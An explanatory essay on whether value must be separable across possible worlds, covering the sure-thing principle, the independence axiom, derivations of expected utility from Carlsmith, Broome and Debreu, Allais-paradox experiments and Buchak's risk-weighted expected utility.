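# Must value be separable across possible worlds? Expected utility, the independence axiom and Allais preferences

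## What does it mean for value to be separable across possible worlds?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and desires. On the orthodox account, expected utility theory, an agent facing uncertainty should choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, we assign each possible outcome a number for how good it is, weight that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Adding them up assumes separability, which means that what would happen if a coin landed heads contributes to a gamble's value in the same way whatever would happen if it landed tails. Philosophers and economists have argued about this assumption since the early 1950s, because many people's choices violate it and it is not obvious that all of those people are making a mistake.

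### States, outcomes and expected utility

*On expected utility, part 2* (2022), the second of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's four essays on the theory, gives an example. You have grown a garden and would like to go for a walk this afternoon, but you have heard that a family of deer is passing through and trampling gardens. If you stay at home, you can shoo them away. Either the deer will come to your garden or they won't, and decision theorists call these two possibilities states. Your act and the state together determine what you get, which is called the outcome.

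| | Deer come | No deer |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | walk, no garden (0) | walk and garden (1) |
| Stay | garden, no walk (0.9) | garden, no walk (0.9) |

The numbers in brackets are utilities for someone who would give up ten walks to save the garden. If the probability of deer is 5%, the expected utility of walking is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which is higher than the 0.9 for standing guard. If the probability is 20%, the expected utility of walking drops to 0.8, so you should stand guard. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability is 10%.

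Utilities must contain more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two 50-50 gambles, one over outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other over outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but now the second gamble has the higher average, 5 against 3. So the sizes of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities must be meaningful. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by four and adding one doesn't change how the gambles rank.

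An agent prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when it considers A more desirable or choiceworthy than B. We write A ≽ B when the agent either prefers A to B or is indifferent between them. A lottery specifies a gamble's outcomes and their probabilities, but not the states in which those outcomes occur. The lottery ApC gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

### Choosing a world from outside it

In the third essay of his series, Carlsmith builds a purer choice than the one about the deer. You are in heaven with God, who is deciding what world to create. God has a finite menu of worlds and a spinning wheel that he can divide as finely as he likes, and he asks you to choose between lotteries whose prizes are entire worlds. You may send a ghostly copy of yourself to inspect the worlds in any depth and think for as long as you want. If you are indifferent, God flips a coin. If you refuse to choose,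 he throws the two lotteries to his dog, Fido, and takes the one Fido drools on more. Neither you nor God belongs to any of the worlds, which Carlsmith admits sounds silly. Since a world is everything there is, neither of you will ever have existed once you have chosen.

Carlsmith treats whole worlds as the outcomes because leaving something out of an outcome can make a sensible person look inconsistent. In an example he borrows from earlier philosophers, a traveller prefers mountaineering to staying at home (staying would be cowardly), Rome to mountaineering (Rome is cultured), and home to Rome (he doesn't actually like holidays). His preferences run in a circle. But staying at home is cowardly if he turned down the mountains, and not if he turned down Rome. If the outcome includes which trip he was offered, staying at home is two different outcomes rather than one. Regret and dread can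 distinguish outcomes in the same way. A world in which you lose a gamble and blame yourself for years is a different outcome from one in which you are just as poor but have no such regret.

The choice between lotteries takes place outside the possible worlds for a related reason. If choosing were an event in the world that resulted, it could add bravery or nerves to the prize, and the prize would then depend on which other lotteries were available. Because you choose in front of God, and not in any of the worlds, your choice can't make you a coward in them. The wheel doesn't affect the prizes either. In ordinary life, states and prizes interact. If you have just eaten a sandwich that may contain deadly poison, you would much rather win $10 million in the state where you survive. When the prizes are whole worlds, "rich and dead" and "rich and alive" are separate outcomes, and each is the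 same whichever segment of the wheel produced it.

Including so much in outcomes creates a problem, which Wolfgang Schwarz describes in *Why MEU?*, a chapter of his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose a mother cares whether her child got a treat through a fair chance process or straight from her hand. "Straight from her hand" is then part of an outcome, and a lottery over such outcomes would be contradictory, because a chance process would lead to things that no chance process brought about. God's wheel avoids the contradiction because it stands outside the worlds and can select one in which no coin decided anything. But nobody has ever faced a choice of this kind, so we can only work out what a person would prefer in it by reflection.

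### The sure-thing principle and the independence axiom

Value is separable across worlds if your ranking of what happens in any set of states does not depend on what happens in the other states. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma argues against requiring separability, and illustrates it with a commuter choosing between bicycle and train on a day when it may rain. If her preferences are separable, her ranking of a wet ride against a dry carriage does not depend on what either choice would lead to if it were sunny.

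The formal version needs only a little notation. Let E be a set of states. Write fEh for the gamble that agrees with f on the states in E and with h everywhere else. Preferences are separable if, for every E and all gambles f, g, h and h′,

fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

If value is separable, replacing the shared background h with another, h′, never reverses the choice. This must hold for every set of states, because it can hold for each state individually and still fail for several together. Schwarz illustrates this with flats in *Separability*, another chapter of his textbook. A renter prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 on the beach when the rent is £500, but prefers the beach flat when it is £400. The renter's ranking of sizes, of locations and of prices may each be independent of the other two attributes, but the ranking of combinations of size and location depends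 on the price.

The displayed condition is the statistician Leonard Savage's second postulate, P2, which most decision theorists now call the sure-thing principle. Savage began with a story about a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win, so he buys. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) recount in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage thought the story too loose to serve as an axiom, because it refers to knowledge without defining it, and used it to motivate P2 and two further postulates.

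Carlsmith's own cast of worlds (one of puppies, one of mud, one of flowers, one of frogs) shows P2 at work.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| f | flowers | puppies |
| g | flowers | mud |
| f′ | frogs | puppies |
| g′ | frogs | mud |

Anyone who prefers f to g must prefer f′ to g′. Within each pair, both options give the same outcome on heads, so only tails can matter, and on tails the choice between f and g is the same as the choice between f′ and g′. This reasoning doesn't use probabilities, so it applies even if the coin is bent and you have no idea how badly.

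The independence axiom applies the same idea to lotteries: A ≻ B if and only if ApC ≻ BpC, for every C and every p above 0 and below 1, where ApC is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If you prefer a world of puppies to a world of mud, then you prefer a 30% chance of puppies with flowers otherwise to a 30% chance of mud with flowers otherwise. You have the same chance of flowers either way, however you feel about them. This version takes the probabilities as given and doesn't mention states.

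A second difference in form is that independence links your view of a gamble to your view of getting puppies or mud for certain, whereas P2 links gambles only to other gambles. Savage needed another postulate, P3, to guarantee that someone who prefers one outcome to another for certain also prefers it in each state that has any chance of occurring. Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) that independence and the sure-thing principle are equivalent if the probabilities are known, two gambles that yield the same lottery are always equally good, and the usual assumptions about ordering and continuity hold. God's wheel is designed to meet the first two conditions.

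Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, gives an example of preferences that separability forbids. Put in terms of Carlsmith's worlds, someone prefers puppies for certain to a coin flip between puppies and flowers, and also prefers flowers for certain to that flip. She wants the outcome on tails to match the outcome on heads, so her ranking of puppies and flowers on tails reverses with the background, which violates P2. Liu argues that the businessman's reasoning, on one natural reading, does not rule out her preferences. It applies only to a person who prefers one thing given tails whatever happens on heads, and she has no such preference. In that sense, P2 is stronger than the reasoning Savage used to motivate it. Baccelli and Hartmann do prove P2 equivalent to a principle of case-by-case reasoning, but their principle applies under a weaker condition. It requires a preference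 in each case against only one fixed background, whereas Liu requires it against all of them.

### Where the principles came from

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms for expected utility in 1944 without explicitly stating independence, though textbooks now list it among them. Fishburn and Wakker found no explicit statement of it even in the third edition of 1953, and they trace the resulting confusion to a technical choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent, rather than individual lotteries. This makes sense only if replacing A by an equally good A′ leaves the mixture ApC equally good, which is already a form of independence. Norman Dalkey noticed this in a 1949 memorandum at the RAND Corporation, and Edmond Malinvaud pointed it out in print in 1952. By then Jacob Marschak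 and John Nash had each stated the condition explicitly, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Savage developed the sure-thing principle between 1950 and 1952, and made it the basis of a 1954 theory that derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did supply the intuition. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, and economists call such goods complements. The possible results of a gamble cannot be complements, because they are mutually exclusive. If a coin toss pays a left shoe on heads and a right shoe on tails, the winner never gets both, so neither shoe makes the other more valuable. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the independence axiom only in 1950, by his own account after much brooding over the words "mutually exclusive". The argument works well for goods like shoes, but it is less decisive against someone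 who values a feature of the gamble as a whole, such as its safety, which no single state contains.

### Value inside a world, and caution about money

Economists had met separability earlier, in the theory of consumer demand, where it applies to bundles of goods. That condition is mathematically the same as Savage's, but it is less plausible for goods because, unlike states, the goods in a bundle occur together. The value of a left shoe, for example, depends on whether you also have the right one. The general idea applies to any set of "locations", which may be goods, moments, people or states, and one can accept it for one kind of location without accepting it for the others.

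So separability across worlds does not imply that the value of a world is a sum over the people, times or goods in it. Schwarz mentions a drinker who enjoys wine now and then but not every day, so the value of a glass on Tuesday depends on whether there was one on Monday. He also describes an agent who cares about her own pleasure and that of three friends, but who values equality enough to prefer levels of 2, 2, 2 and 2 to levels of 2, 2, 2 and 8. Both can satisfy independence, because they can assign a utility to the whole week or the whole distribution and then weight those utilities by probability. Deriving a sum over people requires an extra premise, and John Harsanyi supplied one in 1955: if everyone is indifferent between two options, lotteries included, they are equally good, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is better. Together with expected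 utility for each person and for society, this premise implies that social value is a sum of individual utilities. Someone who rejects the sum can reject the premise and keep independence. Carlsmith often counts lives saved in his examples, where each life plausibly adds its value regardless of the others, but *On expected utility, part 2* calls this the easy mode of the theory.

Separability also allows caution about money. Consider a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing. Its average payout is £200, but many people would rather have £100 for certain. Schwarz represents their preference with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the utility of the sure £100. This utility function is concave, meaning that each further pound adds less utility than the one before. Expected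 utility theory does exclude caution about utility itself, since a gamble with an expected utility of 0.8 is exactly as good as a sure outcome with a utility of 0.8. Schwarz finds it strange that economists explain risk aversion this way, because a person might value every penny as much as the last and still avoid risk.

### Carlsmith's position on independence

Carlsmith accepts the independence axiom and gives two reasons. The first is the point about flowers, that an equal chance of the same thing on both sides gives no reason to choose between them. The second is that planning and acting should be consistent. Suppose God announces that on heads he will create the world of flowers, and on tails he will let you pick puppies or mud, and he offers to take your answer before the flip. Carlsmith sees no reason for this answer to differ from the one you would give after seeing tails. He adds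 that someone whose answers differed could end up paying to swap one way and then paying again to swap back.

Carlsmith acknowledges that people often violate the independence axiom. He cites the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people favor certainty in a way that no assignment of utilities to sums of money can reproduce. He is not very worried by this when the axiom is taken as a guide to how one ought to choose, especially if the worlds being compared already include any fear, nervousness or regret. He discusses the matter in one short paragraph and does not develop a theory in which independence fails.

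## How does separability lead to expected utility?

If a person's preferences among God's lotteries are separable across worlds and meet a few other conditions, we can assign utilities to the worlds so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, even if she has no numbers in mind when she compares them. There are two main ways to derive this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from the independence axiom and measures each world against a gamble between the best world and the worst. A more general argument starts from separability across locations of any kind and measures a gain at one location by the loss at another that would offset it. Both derivations take the probabilities as given.

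### Three more axioms

Besides independence, the theorem needs three axioms, which apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then ApC ≻ B ≻ AqC for some p and q above 0 and below 1.

Carlsmith defends completeness because he sees no reason to let, say, a dog make the choice for him. Finding lotteries incomparable can also cost you money. Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and you can't compare either of them with B. If you are willing to swap things you can't compare, you may swap A+ for B and B for A, then pay a dollar to get A+ back. If you refuse all such swaps, you will miss free chances to get from A to A+ by way of B. Circular preferences can also lose you money, since you would pay for a series of trades that takes you back to where you started. Carlsmith grants that people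 have replies to these arguments, such as planning ahead, and doesn't pursue them far.

Continuity rules out treating one outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. It implies that you would accept some risk of death for dinner at a better restaurant. Carlsmith thinks you would, though this can seem false, because the risk can be as small as we like, far smaller than the risk you already take by walking a few blocks to the restaurant. But the theorem doesn't apply to someone who values heaven infinitely, and cookies and mud only finitely, because she prefers any chance of heaven to certain cookies, even if she will almost certainly get mud.

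### A world's utility as a chance of the best world

Suppose you prefer puppies to frogs, frogs to flowers, and flowers to mud. We can give puppies a utility of 1 and mud a utility of 0. To find the utility of frogs, we ask what chance of puppies, with mud otherwise, would be exactly as good to you as frogs for certain. We then do the same for flowers. If your answers are 80% for frogs and 10% for flowers, their utilities are 0.8 and 0.1.

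This definition works only if there is exactly one such chance. To show that there is, we first need to know that a higher chance of puppies is always better. Compare a 90% chance of puppies with a 50% chance, and line up the outcomes on God's wheel:

| Share of the wheel | 10% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of puppies | mud | puppies | puppies |
| 50% chance of puppies | mud | mud | puppies |

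The two lotteries differ only in the middle segment, where one gives puppies and the other gives mud. Independence lets us ignore the rest of the wheel, so the 90% chance of puppies is better. Two different chances of puppies therefore can't both be exactly as good as frogs.

Continuity guarantees that at least one chance of puppies makes the gamble exactly as good as frogs. As we raise the chance of puppies from 0 to 100%, the gamble goes from worse than frogs to better than frogs, so there is a boundary above which it is better than frogs and below which it isn't. If the gamble at the boundary were better than frogs, then by continuity we could mix in a little more mud and still have something better than frogs. But its chance of puppies would be below the boundary, where no gamble is better than frogs. The same argument, mixing in more puppies instead of mud, shows that the boundary gamble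 can't be worse than frogs.

We need independence again to value a lottery over worlds in the middle of the ranking. Take a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers. Frogs are exactly as good as an 80% chance of puppies, so we can put that gamble in place of the frogs without making the lottery better or worse. (If A and B are equally good, independence implies that neither ApC nor BpC is better than the other.) We can likewise replace the flowers with a 10% chance of puppies. The overall chance of puppies is then

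0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31,

with mud otherwise. So the lottery has a utility of 0.31, which is also its expected utility. The same reasoning gives u(ApB) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B) for any lotteries A and B. Since a higher chance of puppies is always better, you always prefer the lottery with the higher number.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out this derivation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Li uses independence in the same places: to show that more of the better outcome is better, that only one chance can match a given world, and that equally good things can be substituted for each other. But Li's continuity axiom is too strong, because it also applies when B is as good as A. It then requires some mixture of A with something worse to be better than A, which independence forbids. As written, Li's axioms fit only someone who is indifferent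 between all lotteries. Restricting continuity to cases where A ≻ B ≻ C, as above, removes the conflict. The theorem itself is not in doubt, because Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, had already used another proof checker, Isabelle, to prove that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for expected utility.

### What remains without independence

Someone can reject independence and still accept part of it. Meng, Webb and Zank (2024), in *Mixture Independence Foundations for Expected Utility*, split the axiom into four logically independent conditions. One of them, monotonicity, amounts to the principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one is an improvement. We needed only this principle to compare the 90% and 50% chances of puppies. So a person who accepts monotonicity and continuity can still assign every lottery a number,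 which is the chance of puppies she finds exactly as good.

Without the rest of independence, though, she may not value a mixture at the average of its parts. She might agree that frogs are as good as an 80% chance of puppies and flowers as good as a 10% chance, but consider a lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers only as good as a 26% chance of puppies, rather than 31%. Her numbers still rank all the lotteries in order of preference, but they aren't linear in the probabilities. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows rankings of this kind. Her preferences violate the principle that equally good gambles can be substituted for each other inside a larger lottery. Ozbek (2024) makes this principle a separate axiom from the requirement that each outcome taken alone has a matching gamble.

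Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, show how far from expected utility such a person can be. They measure her departure by gaps like the one in the example between the 26% she reports and the 31% that substitution gives. If all such gaps are smaller than some number ε, there is an expected utility function whose value for any lottery over n ≥ 2 worlds differs from hers by less than (n − 1)ε. If her gaps are all below 0.06, for example, the difference is less than 0.06 for lotteries over two worlds and less than 0.18 for lotteries over four.

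Chambers and Echenique also relax independence directly. When A and B are equally good, they require only that shifting the probability in one of the two mixtures by less than ε can make the mixtures equally good. This weakens the guarantee to ε times the square of the number of worlds on the menu. With ε = 0.02, that is 0.32 for four worlds and 1.28 for eight, and 1.28 guarantees nothing because all the utilities lie between 0 and 1. So we can treat someone who violates independence slightly as an approximate expected utility maximizer, at least when the menu is short. The result gives her no reason to stop violating independence, and someone who avoids risk on principle may violate it by a lot.

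### A common unit across locations

Carlsmith takes the more general derivation from the philosopher John Broome, who credits the proof to the economist Gérard Debreu. A ranking is strongly separable if every set of locations is separable from the rest. It is additive if we can give each location its own utility function so that the option with the higher total is always better. If a ranking is complete, transitive and suitably continuous, and at least three locations affect it, then it is additive if and only if it is strongly separable. Debreu's 1960 paper, *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, uses one mathematical result about three families of parallel lines in a plane to cover both choices involving chance and choices between combinations of independent factors.

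Additive rankings are separable because locations where two options agree add the same amount to both totals. To get from separability to an additive ranking, we have to construct the utilities. Carlsmith uses three planets. We pick any outcome on each planet and label it 0, then pick a better outcome for planet 1 and label it 1. The improvement from 0 to 1 on planet 1 is our unit. On planet 2, we find the outcome that exactly makes up for losing that improvement and label it 1, so that (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 0). We label as 2 the outcome for which (1, 1, 0) ~ (0, 2, 0), and so on. We do the same on planet 3. To extend the scale on planet 1, we use the step from 0 to 1 on planet 2 as the unit, so that (2, 0, 0) ~ (1, 1, 0).

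We now have units on every planet, but we still have to show that they always trade one for one. For any b and c, the construction gives

(0, b + 1, c) ~ (1, b, c) ~ (0, b, c + 1).

So when planet 1 has outcome 0, moving a unit from planet 2 to planet 3 makes no difference. Planets 2 and 3 together are separable from planet 1, so this is also true when planet 1 has any other outcome. Planets 1 and 3 together are separable from planet 2, so a similar step shows that moving units between planets 1 and 3 makes no difference either.

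We can use these exchanges to compare (3, 4, 2) with (1, 5, 9). If we start from (1, 5, 9) and move one unit from planet 2 to planet 3, we get (1, 4, 10). Moving eight units from planet 3 to planet 1 then gives (9, 4, 2), which is as good as (1, 5, 9). It is also better than (3, 4, 2), because the two differ only on planet 1, where 9 is better than 3. So (1, 5, 9) is better than (3, 4, 2). Since moving units never changes the total, the option with the higher total is always better, and here the totals are 15 and 9. To measure outcomes that fall between whole units, we can repeat the construction with shorter and shorter measuring sticks.

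The proof relies on the separability of pairs of planets. As with the renter's flats, separability of each planet on its own would not be enough. Suppose we value three planets by adding their numbers plus the product of all three. As long as no number is negative, a higher number on any one planet is always an improvement. But (2, 2, 0) is worth 4 and (0, 5, 0) is worth 5, while (2, 2, 1) is worth 9 and (0, 5, 1) is worth 6. The ranking of what happens on planets 1 and 2 reverses when planet 3 changes, so no sum of separate values for each planet can represent the overall ranking. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, used their own counterexamples to prove in Lean that separability of single locations is not enough, and their theorem on additive rankings therefore assumes a condition equivalent to separability for groups. Carlsmith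 notices that a location's ranking could stay the same while the gaps between its outcomes grow or shrink, and is not sure whether this matters. The example shows that it does, and separability of groups rules it out.

With only two locations there are no such groups, so the theorem needs a stronger condition called double cancellation, which Schwarz discusses in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. It requires that if (a₁, b₁) ≽ (a₂, b₂) and (a₂, b₃) ≽ (a₃, b₁), then (a₁, b₃) ≽ (a₃, b₂). Having only two locations is not a problem for a coin flip, because God can always create a third by dividing heads into two smaller segments of the wheel.

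### From a sum over states to expected utility

When the locations are states, strong separability is the sure-thing principle, and Debreu's theorem implies that the value of a lottery is a sum over states. To get from this sum to expected utility, Carlsmith splits the lotteries into equally probable states. Suppose lottery A is a coin flip between puppies and corn, and lottery B gives flowers with probability 20% and frogs with probability 80%. We can use ten states with probability 10% each, so that A gives puppies in five and corn in five, while B gives flowers in two and frogs in eight.

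So far, each segment may have its own utility function. But if the segments are equally probable, it shouldn't matter which world goes with which segment. If B gives flowers in segment 2 and frogs in segment 3, swapping them leaves B just as good, so the difference in utility between flowers and frogs must be the same in both segments. This holds for any two worlds and any two segments, so we can use a single utility function u for all segments. The value of B is then 2u(flowers) + 8u(frogs). Dividing by ten gives 0.2u(flowers) + 0.8u(frogs), which is B's expected utility. If a probability doesn't divide evenly into equal segments, we can approximate it as closely as we like by using more segments.

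This also explains why the formula weights each world by its probability. A world with a probability of 80% gets four times the weight of a world with a probability of 20% because it occurs in four times as many equally probable states, and each state counts once.

### What the second derivation takes for granted

The measuring stick works only if some outcome on another planet exactly makes up for each gain or loss. If a planet can have only mud, flowers or puppies, there may be no such outcome. Schwarz sets continuity aside as a technical condition needed only when there are uncountably many combinations. Carlsmith calls it pretty strong, and he seems closer to the truth, because the construction can fail at its first step when there are few possible outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoid this problem because their wheel can offer any chance of the best world, which gives them fine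 gradations even with a finite set of worlds.

All the options must also have the same locations, which Carlsmith calls a significant constraint. Lotteries can meet it, since we can divide the wheel finely enough to suit all the lotteries being compared. It is harder to meet when the locations are people, because two worlds may contain different people, or different numbers of them.

The proof also moves units around freely, so it assumes that any outcome can occur at any location, whatever the outcomes elsewhere. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets*, warns that earlier authors had underestimated the difficulties when some combinations are unavailable. Savage's theory has this problem in everyday settings, since it requires an act that gives you a sunny day at the park in the state where it rains everywhere all day. If the prizes are entire worlds, Carlsmith suggests,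 we would have to imagine God secretly creating one world on the left, then letting you choose which world he creates on the right for each world he might have made on the left. You would also have to be indifferent to the world on the left. The spinning wheel is simpler, because its segments are not facts about any world that God might create.

Finally, swapping outcomes between equally probable states assumes that the state doesn't affect how good an outcome is. The poisoned sandwich case violates this assumption. The sum over states can still exist, with one utility function for the state in which you live and another for the state in which you die. But we could no longer infer the probabilities from it, because a larger utility gap in one state could reflect either a higher probability or your caring more about money in that state. Carlsmith avoids this problem by making whole worlds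 the prizes.

### Starting from utilities, or from rates of exchange

In both derivations we work out utilities from preferences between lotteries. The philosopher Martin Peterson finds this backwards, because it seems we should already know how good the outcomes are and use that to choose between lotteries. His 2017 argument, as Carlsmith presents it, takes utilities and probabilities as given. Peterson assumes that an act certain to produce utility u is worth u, that an act with better outcomes in every state is better, and that we can divide any choice into equally probable states without changing the value of the acts. He also assumes that we can always make up for a small loss t in one of two equally probable states with some fixed gain b in the other.

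It follows that b must equal t. Suppose a coin flip gives puppies on heads and frogs on tails. Taking t from heads and adding b to tails leaves the gamble exactly as good as before, and so does then taking t from tails and adding b to heads. Both outcomes have now changed by b − t. If b were larger than t, both outcomes would be better than at the start, so the gamble would have to be better, which contradicts its being exactly as good. If b were smaller, both outcomes would be worse, so the gamble would have to be worse, which is also a contradiction.

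We can therefore even out the utilities in any gamble without changing its value. Suppose puppies have a utility of 9 and frogs 4, and a gamble gives a 20% chance of puppies and otherwise frogs. In five equally probable states, its utilities are 9, 4, 4, 4 and 4. Moving one unit from the first state to the second gives 8, 5, 4, 4 and 4. Doing the same for each of the other states gives 5 in every state, so the gamble is worth 5, its expected utility.

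Carlsmith finds this argument weaker than the one from separability, because many utility functions don't satisfy the assumption about compensation. If utility can't exceed 1 and a gamble already gives 1 on both heads and tails, no improvement on tails can make up for a loss on heads. God's finite menu is such a case, since no world on it is better than puppies. Even when utility has no upper limit, the assumption is strong, because it requires the same gain to make up for the same loss however good the two outcomes were to begin with and whatever happens in the other states. Someone who rejects separability, for example because she cares especially about the worst case, has no reason to accept the assumption.

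In his fourth essay, Carlsmith discusses an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that starts from rates of exchange instead. Suppose you value an apple at two oranges at one booth and five at another. You might give up an apple for three oranges at the first booth, then give up four oranges for an apple at the second. You would end up with the same number of apples and one fewer orange. To avoid this, you need to trade at the same rate everywhere. Carlsmith extends the argument to tickets that pay out in different possible worlds: an apple if it rains, an orange if it rains, an apple if it's sunny, and an orange if it's sunny. If you trade consistently, each ticket has a weight, which we can interpret as the probability of the weather multiplied by the value of one more piece of fruit in that weather.

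Expected utility theory needs more than these weights. Carlsmith points out that they don't determine how much of each weight comes from probability and how much from utility, and that they can change with how much fruit you already have. They can also change in a way that violates separability. For example, someone who wants to have the same fruit whether it rains or is sunny will give up more oranges for an apple if it rains when she will also get apples if it's sunny. As long as she offers the same rate at every booth, still nobody can take an orange from her for nothing in this way.

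## Do Allais preferences show that value is not separable?

The best-known violations of separability come from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book in which Buchak defends her alternative to expected utility, sorts the numbers into three groups. In dollars, the options are:

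| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Long shot for $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Long shot for $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people choose the sure million from the top two rows because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. From the bottom two, many of the same people choose the 10% chance of $5 million, because they will probably win nothing either way and 10% feels much like 11%.

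No utility function fits both answers. Let u($0) = 0. Someone who maximizes expected utility prefers the sure million to the gamble only if

u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m), which means 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m).

But she prefers the long shot for $5 million only if 0.10u($5m) > 0.11u($1m). The contradiction holds whatever the two utilities are, so supposing that extra money matters less to the rich doesn't remove it.

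The table shows the conflict with separability. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 (the last column) pay the same whichever option you take, so by the sure-thing principle they shouldn't affect your decision. If you cover that column, the two choices are identical. Savage gave Allais's answers at first, then drew up a table like this one and decided he had made a mistake.

### How often people choose this way

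The pattern is common when the prizes are large and imaginary. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk, 43.6% of 236 students gave Allais's answers and 6.8% violated expected utility in the opposite direction. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller put the same questions to a representative Dutch panel. With a top prize of €5 million, 33.9% gave Allais's answers and 15.5% gave the reverse. These figures fell to 18.5% and 7.1% when the prizes were real and at most €25.

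These rates come from an early version of a reanalysis. The published version, *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko 2022), covers 81 experiments and calls the paradox a fragile finding. The result depends, among other things, on how the experimenter divides the 11 tickets that differ between the options. Allais gave ten of them to the top prize and one to the bottom. Experiments that divide them evenly often find more people violating expected utility in the opposite direction. The way the gambles are presented also matters. When Conlisk broke his gambles into three steps, only 10.8% of participants gave Allais's answers and 17.0% gave the reverse.

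Small real prizes may be a poor test, since Allais thought that certainty matters most when the prize is large compared with what you own. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested this with 955 students in Nairobi. Those playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so that a second choice couldn't make the sure thing in the first less certain. When the middle prize was 100 shillings (about 80 cents), 14.8% took the sure thing in the first choice and 5.1% took the safer long shot in the second. When it was 10,000 shillings, the median student's monthly income, the figures were 56.0% and 31.8%. Expected utility predicts no gap between the two percentages, but the gap grew from 9.8 to 24.1 percentage points with the larger prize.

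Some economists attribute such gaps to random error. Two long shots are closer in expected utility than a sure thing and a gamble, so errors can flip the second choice more often even if everyone's underlying preferences satisfy independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, propose a stricter test, which counts a violation only when the majority prefers the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other. They apply it to a related problem of Allais's, in which the second choice scales down the winning probabilities of the first. Of 143 studies, 41% still show Allais's pattern and 7% show the reverse. The majority preference also changes in the high-stakes choices in Nairobi, though one of the majorities is slim, at 56% of 159 people.

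People may depart further from the other axioms of expected utility than from independence. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, tested all the axioms together, subject by subject. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small compared with departures from completeness, transitivity or the principle that a better chance of better prizes is an improvement. Most rivals to expected utility keep those other axioms and drop only independence, so as descriptions of behavior they may drop the wrong axiom.

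Whether the pattern is a mistake is a separate question, to which people's considered judgments seem more relevant than their first choices. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, recounts a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, who asked participants to choose and then to say which of two prepared arguments was more logical. About 40% made Allais's choices, but 80% preferred the argument for those choices to the argument from the sure-thing principle. In a second experiment, which described the options more qualitatively, 50% did. Because these judgments shifted so much with the description, they are weak evidence for either side.

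### Giving more weight to the worst tickets

Buchak thinks the usual reasoning for Allais's choices is sound. The two long shots have the same worst outcome, so you may as well choose the one with the larger prize. The sure million has a far better worst outcome than the gamble, and you may reasonably care more about that than about the chance of $5 million.

Her theory makes this precise. List a gamble's utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ. You are certain to get at least u₁. Each further step up is a possible gain, and Buchak weights it by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

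REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better. The risk function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility, as the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out. If r(p) is below p in between, the agent discounts gains that she might not get, and so avoids risk.

Suppose r(p) = p², and $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The sure million then scores 1. The gamble offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The long shot for $5 million scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and the long shot for $1 million scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. These scores favor the sure million in the first choice and the long shot for $5 million in the second, which matches Allais's preferences. An expected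 utility maximizer with the same utilities would also choose the long shot for $5 million, but would prefer the gamble to the sure million, by 1.09 to 1.

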